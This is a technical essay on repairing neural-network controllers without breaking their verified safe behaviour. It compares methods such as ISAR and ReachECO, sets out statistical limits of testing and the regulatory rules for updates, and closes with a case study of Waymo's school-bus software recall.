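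A local patch avoids the problem of shared weights, since it leaves the actions outside a small area unchanged. But a safe run from a distant start may pass through that area. Suppose a robot moves along a track in hops of 2 metres and must not land in a ditch between 9.5 and 10.5 metres. A patch lengthens the hop to 3 metres whenever the robot is between 5.5 and 7.5 metres. Bold type marks a landing in the ditch:

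| Start (m) | Landing points before the patch (m) | Landing points after the patch (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8, **10** | 2, 4, 6, 9, 11 |
| 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 3, 5, 7, **10** |

The patch repairs the run that starts at 0 but breaks the run that starts at 1, even though that start is 4.5 metres from the patched stretch. A narrower patch, from 5.5 to 6.5 metres, would repair the first run without affecting the second. Engineers have to know where the safe runs land to choose that range, and they cannot learn this from a guarantee about the network's outputs, like the one Fu and Li prove for their patches.

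### Which regions the repair protects

Lu and colleagues use the regions of starting states from the opening section, with the verifier Verisig's result and 100 simulated starts for each. A region counts as failing if any of these starts fails. The repair problem then becomes:

maximise the number of failing regions in which all 100 samples succeed under the new controller,

provided that every region Verisig verified for the old controller also passes verification for the new one.

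The original controller always meets this condition, so the problem has a solution even if no improvement is possible.

The requirement to keep verified behaviour protects only regions with a proof. For the underwater vehicle, Verisig verified 141 of the 1,104 regions without a known failure, so the repair could still break the controller's behaviour in the other 963. For the mountain car, it verified 366 of 377 such regions. Smaller regions are easier to verify but increase the computing time. Engineers can also choose which starting states to protect, for example every starting state in the living room for a hospital robot.

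*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) requires a repair to keep a verified set of starting states safe. Its method works only for a special type of network and handles one counterexample at a time, but it predates the work of Lu and colleagues, who write that no earlier research on repairing neural controllers had addressed preserving verified behaviour.

### How ISAR searches

ISAR works through the failing regions one at a time:

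1. Run the verifier on every region and simulate 100 random starts from each. Protect the samples from the verified regions.
2. Sort the failing regions by their samples' total robustness score and pick the one with the highest total, which is probably the easiest to repair.
3. Search for new weights that raise the scores of the failing samples in that region.
4. Simulate the samples from all the remaining failing regions again. If every sample in a region now succeeds, add the region to the protected ones.
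5. Return to step 2 until no failing regions are left or progress stops.
6. Run the verifier on every region again.

Since each repaired region joins the protected ones, later rounds cannot undo an earlier repair on the sampled starts.

The search in step 3 maximises a quantity called the energy:

E(θ) = (average score of the failing samples) + λ·(average of log(score) over the protected samples).

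Here θ stands for the network's weights, and λ sets the importance of protection. The experiments used λ = 1. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a score approaches zero. A score of 1 contributes 0, a score of 0.1 contributes −2.3, and a score of 0.001 contributes −6.9. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so a protected sample that fails contributes a fixed −1,000.

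The barrier is averaged over all protected samples, so it protects each one only weakly. For the underwater vehicle, which has 14,100 protected samples, lowering one sample's score from 1 to 0.001 reduces the energy by only 0.0005. Even a failure reduces it by just 0.07, which a small gain in the failing region could outweigh. ISAR therefore also rejects any weight change that brings a protected sample's score below zero, and this rule probably provides most of the protection.

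The search method, simulated annealing, adds a small random number to every weight and computes the new energy. If the energy rises and no protected sample fails, ISAR keeps the change. If the energy falls by a small amount, ISAR may still keep the change, which helps the search leave a local peak. For an energy that the search maximises, the probability of accepting a worse step should be

exp(Δe/τ),

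where Δe is the change in energy (negative for a worse step) and τ is the "temperature". In the experiments, τ started at 1 and fell by 5 per cent after each of 100 steps. A loss of 0.05 thus has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance at first, about 52 per cent after 50 steps and almost none at the end.

Lu and colleagues print this probability as exp(−Δe/τ) in both papers. That sign is correct when the search minimises the energy. When the search maximises it, the formula gives a value above 1 for every worse step, so the search would accept every worse step that didn't break a protected sample. If their program contains the same error, the search was close to a random walk within the set of weights that kept the protected samples safe.

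### What ISAR repaired

Both experiments used small networks, with about 1,200 weights for the underwater vehicle and 340 for the mountain car. Lu and colleagues also ran a version of ISAR without the barrier or the rejection rule. The table shows how many regions each controller left in each class.

| Controller | Verified | No failure found, but no proof | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 |
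| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR without protection | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
| Mountain car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 |
| Mountain car, ISAR without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 |

ISAR repaired 730 of the vehicle's 896 failing start regions (81.4 per cent) and 123 of the mountain car's 523 (23.5 per cent). Every region that Verisig had verified before the repair passed again afterwards. For the vehicle, the worst score in each region, averaged over all regions, rose from 1.49 to 4.51 metres.

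The evidence for the vehicle's repaired regions is mostly weak. The number of verified regions rose by 32, so at most 32 of the 730 repairs are proven. The others passed 100 simulations, but a region where 3 per cent of starting states fail would pass that test about one time in 20. The search also used the same 100 samples to choose the weights, so the new controller may do better on them than on other starting states in the region. The mountain-car repairs are better supported, since the number of verified regions rose by 103.

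The mountain-car figures also suggest a regression. If ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, 400 should remain, but the table lists 410. The verified regions all passed again, so unless the table contains an error, ISAR broke ten of the 11 regions that had no known failure and no proof. This doesn't violate the condition, because ISAR never protected those regions, but an engineer would still count them as regressions.

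Without protection, the search lost nine verified regions for the vehicle and 29 for the mountain car. For the vehicle, the number of failing regions fell by exactly 730, the number the search repaired, so none of the nine contains a known failure. These nine are no longer verified but may still be safe. For the mountain car, 29 regions that had passed all their samples before the repair had failing starts afterwards. Protection therefore prevented real failures there, but it also reduced the number of repaired regions from 189 to 123.

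In another variant, Lu and colleagues replaced simulated annealing with gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the energy fastest. This variant repaired nothing in either system, because no step improved the energy without making a protected sample fail. They attribute this to the energy's many local peaks, but that explanation is incomplete, since even a step size of 0.0001 failed while random changes to all the weights succeeded. Gradient ascent also needed a smoothed approximation of the robustness score, which could have pointed it in the wrong direction.

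### Using two controllers

Lu and colleagues considered giving each region its own controller but rejected the idea because storing and running so many networks would take too much memory and computation. For these two systems, though, a pair of networks might be enough. A system could use the original network when it starts in a region without a known failure and the unprotected repair when it starts anywhere else.

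On the mountain car, this would repair 189 regions instead of ISAR's 123, and it would lose no proofs because the old network would still control every run from a verified region. It would also avoid breaking the regions that have no proof. The choice of network has to stay fixed for the whole run, since switching halfway would create unverified runs.

This alternative requires the system to determine its starting state accurately enough to identify the region, which for the underwater vehicle means within 0.1 metres and 1 degree. Each run also needs a clear beginning. Unlike a mountain car, a cruise controller in continuous traffic doesn't have one, so a single network that works from every state is more useful there.

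### The comparison with other repairs

The 2025 article compares ISAR with mixed-integer repair, minimally deviating repair, a tube MPC shield, and two reinforcement learning methods, STLGym and F-MDP, that use the robustness score as the reward. Lu and colleagues combined STLGym and F-MDP with three standard learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and SAC. The table shows the percentage of failing regions that each method repaired.

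| Method | Underwater vehicle (%) | Mountain car (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ISAR | 81.4 | 23.5 |
| STLGym with A2C | 81.3 | 11.1 |
| STLGym with PPO | 69.5 | 6.5 |
| STLGym with SAC | almost none | 23.9 |
| F-MDP with A2C | 70.5 | 11.5 |
| F-MDP with PPO | 80.2 | 6.5 |
| F-MDP with SAC | almost none | 27.3 |
| Mixed-integer repair | fewer than ISAR | 4.8 |
| Minimally deviating repair | fewer than ISAR | 6.7 |

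(The article's discussion also gives 23.9 per cent for ISAR on the mountain car. That is probably a slip, since 123 of 523 is 23.5 per cent and 23.9 is the figure for STLGym with SAC.)

ISAR repairs failures little or no better than the best reinforcement learning results, but the methods differ in how much verified behaviour they broke. On the mountain car, reinforcement learning with SAC lost 89.1 per cent of the verified regions. The two imitation methods, mixed-integer repair and minimally deviating repair, lost 89.1 and 91.3 per cent while repairing very little. On the underwater vehicle, the imitation methods lost no verified regions, but reinforcement learning with A2C and PPO lost some in the corner of the map farthest from the failing starts.

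The regressions probably occurred because Lu and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning methods only on runs from failing starts, so nothing in the training rewarded the network for keeping its good behaviour elsewhere. Adding runs from the verified regions would have been an obvious improvement. The experiment shows that these methods can cause severe regressions when engineers ignore preservation, but it doesn't show how well they would do with those runs added.

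F-MDP was also at a disadvantage because Lu and colleagues removed the input for its progress flag after training, so the final network lacked information it had learned to use. For the mountain car, this flag recorded whether the car had gathered enough momentum. Even so, F-MDP with A2C and PPO considerably enlarged the vehicle's verified area.

The imitation methods had too little training data. The data came from a model predictive controller that had to succeed from the failing starts. For the mountain car, the controller succeeded from only two of 8,173, which gave 220 state-action pairs. The poor results therefore reflect the limits of this planner more than those of imitation. Zhou and colleagues successfully used minimally deviating repair on a mountain car when their planner could find safe actions.

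The shield leaves the network unchanged, so Lu and colleagues tested it on ten samples per region instead of verifying it. On the underwater vehicle, the shield broke 4.9 per cent of the safe samples and fixed 26.6 per cent of the failing ones. On the mountain car, it broke 41.8 per cent and fixed 3.1 per cent. According to the article, ISAR fixed 81.9 per cent of the failing samples on the underwater vehicle and 15.1 per cent on the mountain car, and broke none of the safe ones. The region counts suggest, however, that ISAR broke ten unprotected mountain-car regions. If it did, the claim about safe samples can hold only because the samples missed the new failures.

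The counts behind the mountain-car percentages are also doubtful. According to the article, 827 of the 9,000 samples succeeded before repair, which implies a failure rate of 91 per cent. But every start in a verified region must succeed, so the 366 verified regions, with ten samples each, should account for at least 3,660 successes. Unless the two figures come from different controllers, one of them is wrong. The 41.8 per cent is a share of the successful samples, so it is uncertain too.

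Methods with similar repair rates can lose very different amounts of verified behaviour. On the mountain car, ISAR and STLGym with SAC repaired almost the same share of failing regions, but ISAR kept all the proofs while STLGym with SAC lost nearly nine in ten. The comparison is weaker evidence of which method is best, because Lu and colleagues developed ISAR and the other methods had no means of protecting verified regions.

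### Time and scale

ISAR's search took 1,560 seconds for the underwater vehicle and 360 for the mountain car, compared with 27 and 15 seconds without protection. The imitation methods trained in under a second, but generating their data took 3,103 and 2,513 seconds. The shield's times of 17,687 and 15,580 seconds are for running it on thousands of starts, not for repairing a controller.

Verification takes far longer than the search, averaging 360 seconds per region for the vehicle and 1,975 for the mountain car, and ISAR has to verify every region twice. Even on 40 processors, which Lu and colleagues used in their earlier experiments, the two rounds of verification would take about 10 hours for the vehicle and 25 for the mountain car.

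In the worst case, the search time grows with the square of the number of regions, because ISAR may need a separate search for every failing region, and each search simulates samples from every protected region at every step. ISAR repaired the underwater vehicle's 730 failing regions in only seven rounds, because one change often repairs many regions at once. But if the vehicle's starting speed could also vary, and engineers divided it into ten intervals, there would be 20,000 regions instead of 2,000. The worst-case search time would increase a hundredfold and the verification time tenfold.

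Large networks are also a problem for ISAR because it changes all the weights at random. The more weights there are, the less likely a random change is to help one region without harming another. Both experiments relied on an exact model of the plant.

ISAR checks only samples during the search, so a protected region could pass all its simulations and still fail the final verification. This never happened in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but they suggest using more samples or a larger λ if it does. Engineers could also save the network after each round and return to the latest version that passes, though this would require more verification. If no repaired version passes, they still have the original controller.

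### Proofs during the repair

Santa Cruz and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by making the proof part of the repair. Their networks are structured so that the output is always one of a fixed list of linear functions of the state, whose coefficients are weights of the network. An engineer can therefore see which function is responsible for an unsafe action and change it directly. The method then adjusts the other functions, if necessary, so that the network still selects the repaired one at the counterexample.

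To protect the safe starts, the method limits how far the system can move from any of them. If β bounds the movement in one step and L bounds how much a difference between two states can grow per step, the distance from the start after T steps is at most

β·(1 + L + L² + … + L^T).

If this is less than the distance to the nearest unsafe state, every run from the protected set is safe. The method allows only weights that keep β and L small enough to meet this condition. The repair can therefore change the safe runs as long as they remain safe, unlike a patch that avoids them.

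Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and repaired a counterexample in about eight seconds. However, the preserved guarantee covered only seven steps of 0.01 seconds, in which the car, moving at 0.3 metres per second, travels about 2 centimetres. The protected starts were more than 3 metres from the unsafe zone, so no controller could have broken the guarantee. The bound was also loose, at about 3.2. Over a longer horizon it would soon exceed the distance to the unsafe zone, and the method could no longer prove the guarantee.

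A newer method, ReachECO, uses a verifier throughout the repair. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each. The verifier computes, step by step, a set of boxes that contains every state the system could reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for another action that keeps the system safe from there. If none exists, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, it goes back one step and looks for a correction there.

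Repairs for different failures may need different actions in the same cell. ReachECO then uses a solver to find one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, preferably close to the original actions. If the solver finds no such combination, ReachECO looks for corrections at earlier steps. Since a patch can send runs to new places, as with the hopping robot, ReachECO resumes verification from the earliest step that the change could affect.

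If ReachECO succeeds, it certifies every starting state in the chosen set, including any that engineers had verified before. Unlike ISAR, which can return a partial repair, ReachECO certifies either the whole set or nothing. Engineers therefore have to exclude starting states from which no controller could avoid an accident. For cruise control, Kresse and colleagues excluded them using a formula for the states in which braking comes too late.

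ReachECO repaired and certified all five cruise controllers for runs of any length behind a car at constant speed. When ReachECO was given only the set of collision states, verification and repair took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6 per cent of the cells. The average reward across the five controllers rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so the repair did not make the cars safer by worsening their performance on the task. After 200,000 further training steps, STLGym had produced no controller that was safe in every test.

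In another experiment, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier then certified the car. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether these changes removed rare failures or only made the verifier's envelope smaller. Either way, the proof may justify 39 small changes. The same approach might help with the underwater vehicle's many regions that have neither a proof nor a known failure, but ReachECO would need a controller with cells instead of an ordinary network. Kresse and colleagues say larger systems are the main challenge, because all their test systems have few state variables and deep searches for safe continuations take a lot of computation.

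### Penalties, rehearsal and training history

The loss of old behaviour is also a central problem in continual learning, where one network learns a sequence of tasks. Researchers there call it catastrophic forgetting. A standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + (c/2)·Σ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ⁰ is the old value of a weight, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for the old task, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Training can change unimportant weights freely but is penalised for changing important ones.

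Such a penalty takes much less computation than ISAR's protection because it doesn't require new simulations of every protected start. But training may still break safe runs if the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty. The importance of a weight is also an average over the old data, so a weight that matters only for a rare emergency stop may get a low value. Engineers could use a penalty to guide the search and still reject candidates that fail a protected sample.

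Lu and colleagues point out that continual learning moves from one task to another, whereas repair improves performance on the same task. They leave open whether methods for one problem would solve the other, and their comparison doesn't include a continual-learning method.

NeuRecover, a repair tool by Tokui and colleagues (2022), uses a network's training history to limit regressions. If an earlier version of the network handled an input correctly and the final version doesn't, the differences between the two versions suggest which weights to change. Engineers could apply the idea to controllers by comparing whole runs under saved versions of the network. This would help only with behaviour the network had and then lost, and it would not rule out regressions.

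Rehearsal, another approach from continual learning, mixes old examples into the new training data. Kresse and colleagues used it in two of the methods they compared with ReachECO. They retrained controllers on corrected failures and safe behaviour from the original controller, alternating retraining with verification until the verifier certified the result. These repairs succeeded, but they changed the actions in about 97 per cent of the cells for one type of controller and 48 per cent for the other. With the same knowledge of when braking comes too late, ReachECO changed 8 per cent. The certificate covers only collisions, so engineers would have to retest any other quality they valued in the old controller, such as a smooth ride.

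## Checking a repaired system before it is used again

Before releasing a repaired controller, engineers need to know how often it fails and which of its failures are new.

### Counting regressions

Overall safety rates before and after a repair don't show exactly how many regressions it caused, but they do give a range. When Lyu and colleagues retrained their first cruise controller with AutoRepair's MinSat rule, the number of safe test runs fell from 974 to 760 of 1,000. Between 214 and 240 previously safe runs therefore became unsafe, depending on how many of the 26 original failures the repair fixed. The second cruise controller improved from 841 safe runs to 967, but all 33 failures after the repair could be new. The table applies the same arithmetic to five of the AutoRepair results.

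| Controller and rule | Safe before | Safe after | Fewest possible regressions | Most possible regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1, MinSat | 974 | 760 | 214 | 240 |
| Cruise control 2, MinSat | 841 | 967 | 0 | 33 |
| Fuel control 1, Random | 854 | 996 | 0 | 4 |
| Fuel control 2, Similar | 855 | 815 | 40 | 185 |
| Water tank 2, MinSat | 977 | 978 | 0 | 22 |

If nearly all runs are safe after the repair, as with the first fuel controller, there can be few regressions. There can be many more if the repair improves safety only slightly. The water tank had one more safe run after its repair than before, but it could still have had 22 regressions.

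A paired count removes this uncertainty. Engineers run the old and new controllers on the same inputs and compare the results run by run. For the second cruise controller, these are the two extreme possibilities:

| Result of the run | No regressions | As many regressions as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before and after | 841 | 808 |
| Unsafe before, safe after | 126 | 159 |
| Safe before, unsafe after | 0 | 33 |
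| Unsafe before and after | 33 | 0 |

Lyu and colleagues fed the same input signals to the original and repaired controllers, so a paired count would have needed no further simulation. It would also have identified the broken runs. If all 33 involved stop-and-go traffic, for example, engineers would know where to look for the fault.

Comparing each run's robustness scores before and after the repair also shows how much its safety margin has changed. A run whose margin falls from 20 metres to 10 centimetres still counts as safe, but it has lost nearly all its protection against a small error in the model.

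Pairing runs of the old and repaired controllers is harder if the simulation contains randomness, such as sensor noise, because the same controller can pass a test close to the limit once and fail it the next time. Engineers can give both controllers the same random noise, or run the old controller twice to see how often results change without any repair.

### What 1,000 tests without a failure can show

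Suppose a repaired controller passes all of its tests. If it fails in a share p of all runs, the probability that n independent tests find no failure is

(1 − p)^n.

If a repaired controller has a probability p of failing each test, the probability that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the controller passes 1,000 such tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If each test represented one journey, a fleet that makes 10,000 journeys a day could still have about 30 failures a day.

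Showing that a repaired system's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The slowest simulation in the AutoRepair experiments took 2.5 seconds per run. At that speed, one computer would need 21 hours for the 30,000 tests and 87 days for the 3 million.

The bound is also much weaker for situations that few of the tests cover. If the car ahead brakes hard in only 40 of the 1,000 tests, a controller that passes all 40 could still fail about 7 per cent of the time in that situation. Engineers who care about emergency braking have to run many separate tests of it.

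The formula is valid only if the tests are random draws from the conditions the system will operate in, and nobody used them to choose the repair. Suppose engineers try 20 repairs on the same 1,000 tests, and each repaired controller has a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent per run. Each controller has a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 passes them all. The final test therefore needs inputs that engineers did not use in the repair, and a new set if the controller fails and they repair it again.

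A falsifier's runs don't fit the formula because it chooses each input based on earlier results, so a thousand runs that find no failure don't bound the failure rate. A release check can use both, along with every input that made an earlier version fail.

### Reusing an old proof

A proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones, so ISAR ends by verifying every region again. Incremental verification is meant to avoid some of this work by reusing the structure of the old proof.

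*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare et al., 2023) does this with a tool called IVAN. It builds on branch and bound, the method behind most complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time. The verifier computes a lower bound on a quantity that must not be negative, such as the margin by which the network's output meets a condition. If the bound is zero or more, the condition holds. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by whether a certain ReLU neuron is on or off, and computes a new bound for each part. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the bound is zero or more at every leaf.

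IVAN stores this tree. When the weights change, it starts with the final parts instead of the whole problem. Suppose the old proof ended with eight parts. The verifier first failed on seven larger parts, so it computed 15 bounds in total. If the same eight parts are small enough for the new network, IVAN computes only eight. It splits any part for which the bound now fails. Since it computes every bound with the new weights, the result is as reliable as a proof from scratch.

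Skipping the failed attempts avoids just under half of the bound computations at best, because a tree with m final parts has m − 1 larger ones. IVAN therefore also drops splits that did little to improve the old bounds and favours the kinds of split that worked well. Ugare and colleagues report geometric mean speedups over verification from scratch of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang et al., 2025) extends the idea with a tool, Olive, that starts with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample. This helps mainly when the new network is unsafe, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample but has to check every part if the network is safe.

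The savings depend on the two networks behaving similarly. A repair that changes a few weights slightly is a good candidate, but the old tree may be less useful after a full retraining. IVAN also checks only the network's outputs, not the closed loop. Even if its best average speed-up carried over to Verisig, verifying all the mountain-car regions one after another would still take about 130 hours, down from 490.

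A local repair could save more verification work in the closed loop. If the repair changes no action in Verisig's envelope for a region, every run from that region stays the same and the old proof remains valid. Engineers would only have to re-verify the regions whose envelopes touch the changed area. This doesn't work for ISAR, which changes every weight and so could change every action.

### From the simulator to the real plant

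The real system can fail even when simulation tests and proofs about a model are correct. One precaution is to require a margin larger than the model's error. The cruise controller's required gap is 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed. If the simulated gap can be wrong by 1 metre and the simulated speed by 0.5 metres per second, the real margin can be 1 + 1.4·0.5 = 1.7 metres smaller than the simulated one. A simulated run that keeps 1.6 metres more than the required gap may therefore be unsafe in the real system. Repairs made with AutoRepair's MinSat rule are especially vulnerable to such errors because the rule aims for small margins.

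Engineers can estimate the simulator's error by giving it the inputs and commands recorded in real runs and comparing its results with what happened in those runs. But those recordings come from the old controller. If the repaired controller makes a car brake earlier and harder, the car may enter states in which nobody has compared the simulator with a real car. Engineers therefore have to repeat the comparison with the new controller, starting where a mistake would do little harm.

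Recorded traffic has a related weakness. Engineers can replace the recorded car with a simulated one that uses the repaired controller, but the other drivers in the recording will not react to it. If the repaired car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A paired comparison on such recordings can therefore show regressions that would not happen on the road. It can also miss regressions that would happen, for example if a real driver responded to hesitant braking by overtaking dangerously.

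Another step is to let the new controller compute actions in a real vehicle while the old one still drives. This shows how the new controller responds to real sensor data, but not where its actions would have taken the car. Finding that out requires tests in which the new controller drives, and these are slow and expensive. A hundred track tests without a failure only show that the failure rate on that track is below about 3 per cent. Releasing the repair to a few vehicles first provides more evidence and limits the damage if the repair is bad.

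### What current rules require after a change

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument that links each claim about the AI component's safety to evidence. The specification also covers the period after release. Test results from the old weights don't by themselves support claims about the repaired ones, so engineers have to replace that evidence or explain why it still applies.

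In the countries that apply it, including those of the European Union, UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, they must assess and record whether it affects any approved system, changes the vehicle's functions or affects another system needed for safe operation. If a change affects an approval, the manufacturer must take it back to the approval authority.

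If installation of an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. This provision does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. The regulation governs how a manufacturer manages changes and doesn't prescribe a regression test for neural networks.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices, the plan contains a description of the intended changes, the manufacturer's protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and release of the update. The assessment compares the modified device with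 the unmodified one and considers the combined effect of several changes.

An insulin pump manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain the pump's controller regularly on new glucose data without a new application each time. A repair after an unexpected failure is harder to cover in the plan, because the manufacturer may not have foreseen the change needed. If an unplanned change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation.

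The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk AI system that has undergone a "substantial modification". This is a change after the system's release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

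An emergency repair is usually unplanned, so the question is whether it affects compliance. Read literally, "affects" could include repairs that improve compliance as well as those that harm it, which would give providers a reason to describe likely repairs in advance.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act itself, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU product-safety laws, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cars are largely outside these provisions because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle-approval law.

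None of these rules sets a maximum number of regressions. In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects after they appear.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus with flashing red lights. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

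Waymo identified the cause as a regression introduced by a software update. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on. The report says the older feature did not cause this behavior until it received the new predictions, so testing either part alone might have missed the problem.

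Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The release also changed other behaviour around school buses. The report doesn't specify whether engineers retrained a network, changed a rule or did something else. It mentions successful validation before the release but gives no test counts.

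On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo had finished installing the fix on every affected car a week earlier. The recall it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles formally recorded the completed update, so no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

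By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that five of the violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because installation continued until 17 November and some cars may still have had the old software. In early December, the district provided seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Its transport director said two or three more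 violations followed the test.

An unfinished installation can't explain these later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists cases on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from 19 December, in which a car appears to slow but not stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update.

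The incident on 12 January had at least partly a different cause from the one in the recall report. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation in which the assistant always answered correctly would not have reproduced this failure, even with a perfect model of the car.

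Some earlier violations may also have had other causes. Waymo's report ties the fault to software it deployed widely in mid-September 2025, but Austin's count starts in August, and the nine violations that Atlanta's schools reported to Education Week (2026) go back to May. If any of these violations happened before the car involved received that software, this fault can't have caused them. The fix could then have worked as intended without making the cars reliably stop for school buses.

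### The missing denominator

In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer defends the company's record by saying that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but a figure based on injuries could not reveal this regression, because the violations caused no injuries.

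The district's comparison also has problems. A police official told FOX 7 that about 98 per cent of those who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one, whereas Waymo received many. But a fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does, so even a very low failure rate per encounter would produce repeated citations. Waymo's 24 violations were also only about 0.3 per cent of the more than 7,000 that the district issued.

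To calculate a meaningful failure rate, investigators need to know how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. It also asked about all relevant software changes since March 2020, the tests Waymo had carried out and the role of remote assistance. With these answers, investigators could compare the failure rate per encounter before the August release, between that release and the fix, and after the fix.

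In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the repair. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but this does not mean that the fix made the cars worse, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following 12, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had fallen from 10 to 2.5.

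Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. If the violations did stop in March, changes made after the November 2025 fix may be responsible. NHTSA has not yet concluded whether the original fix was adequate.
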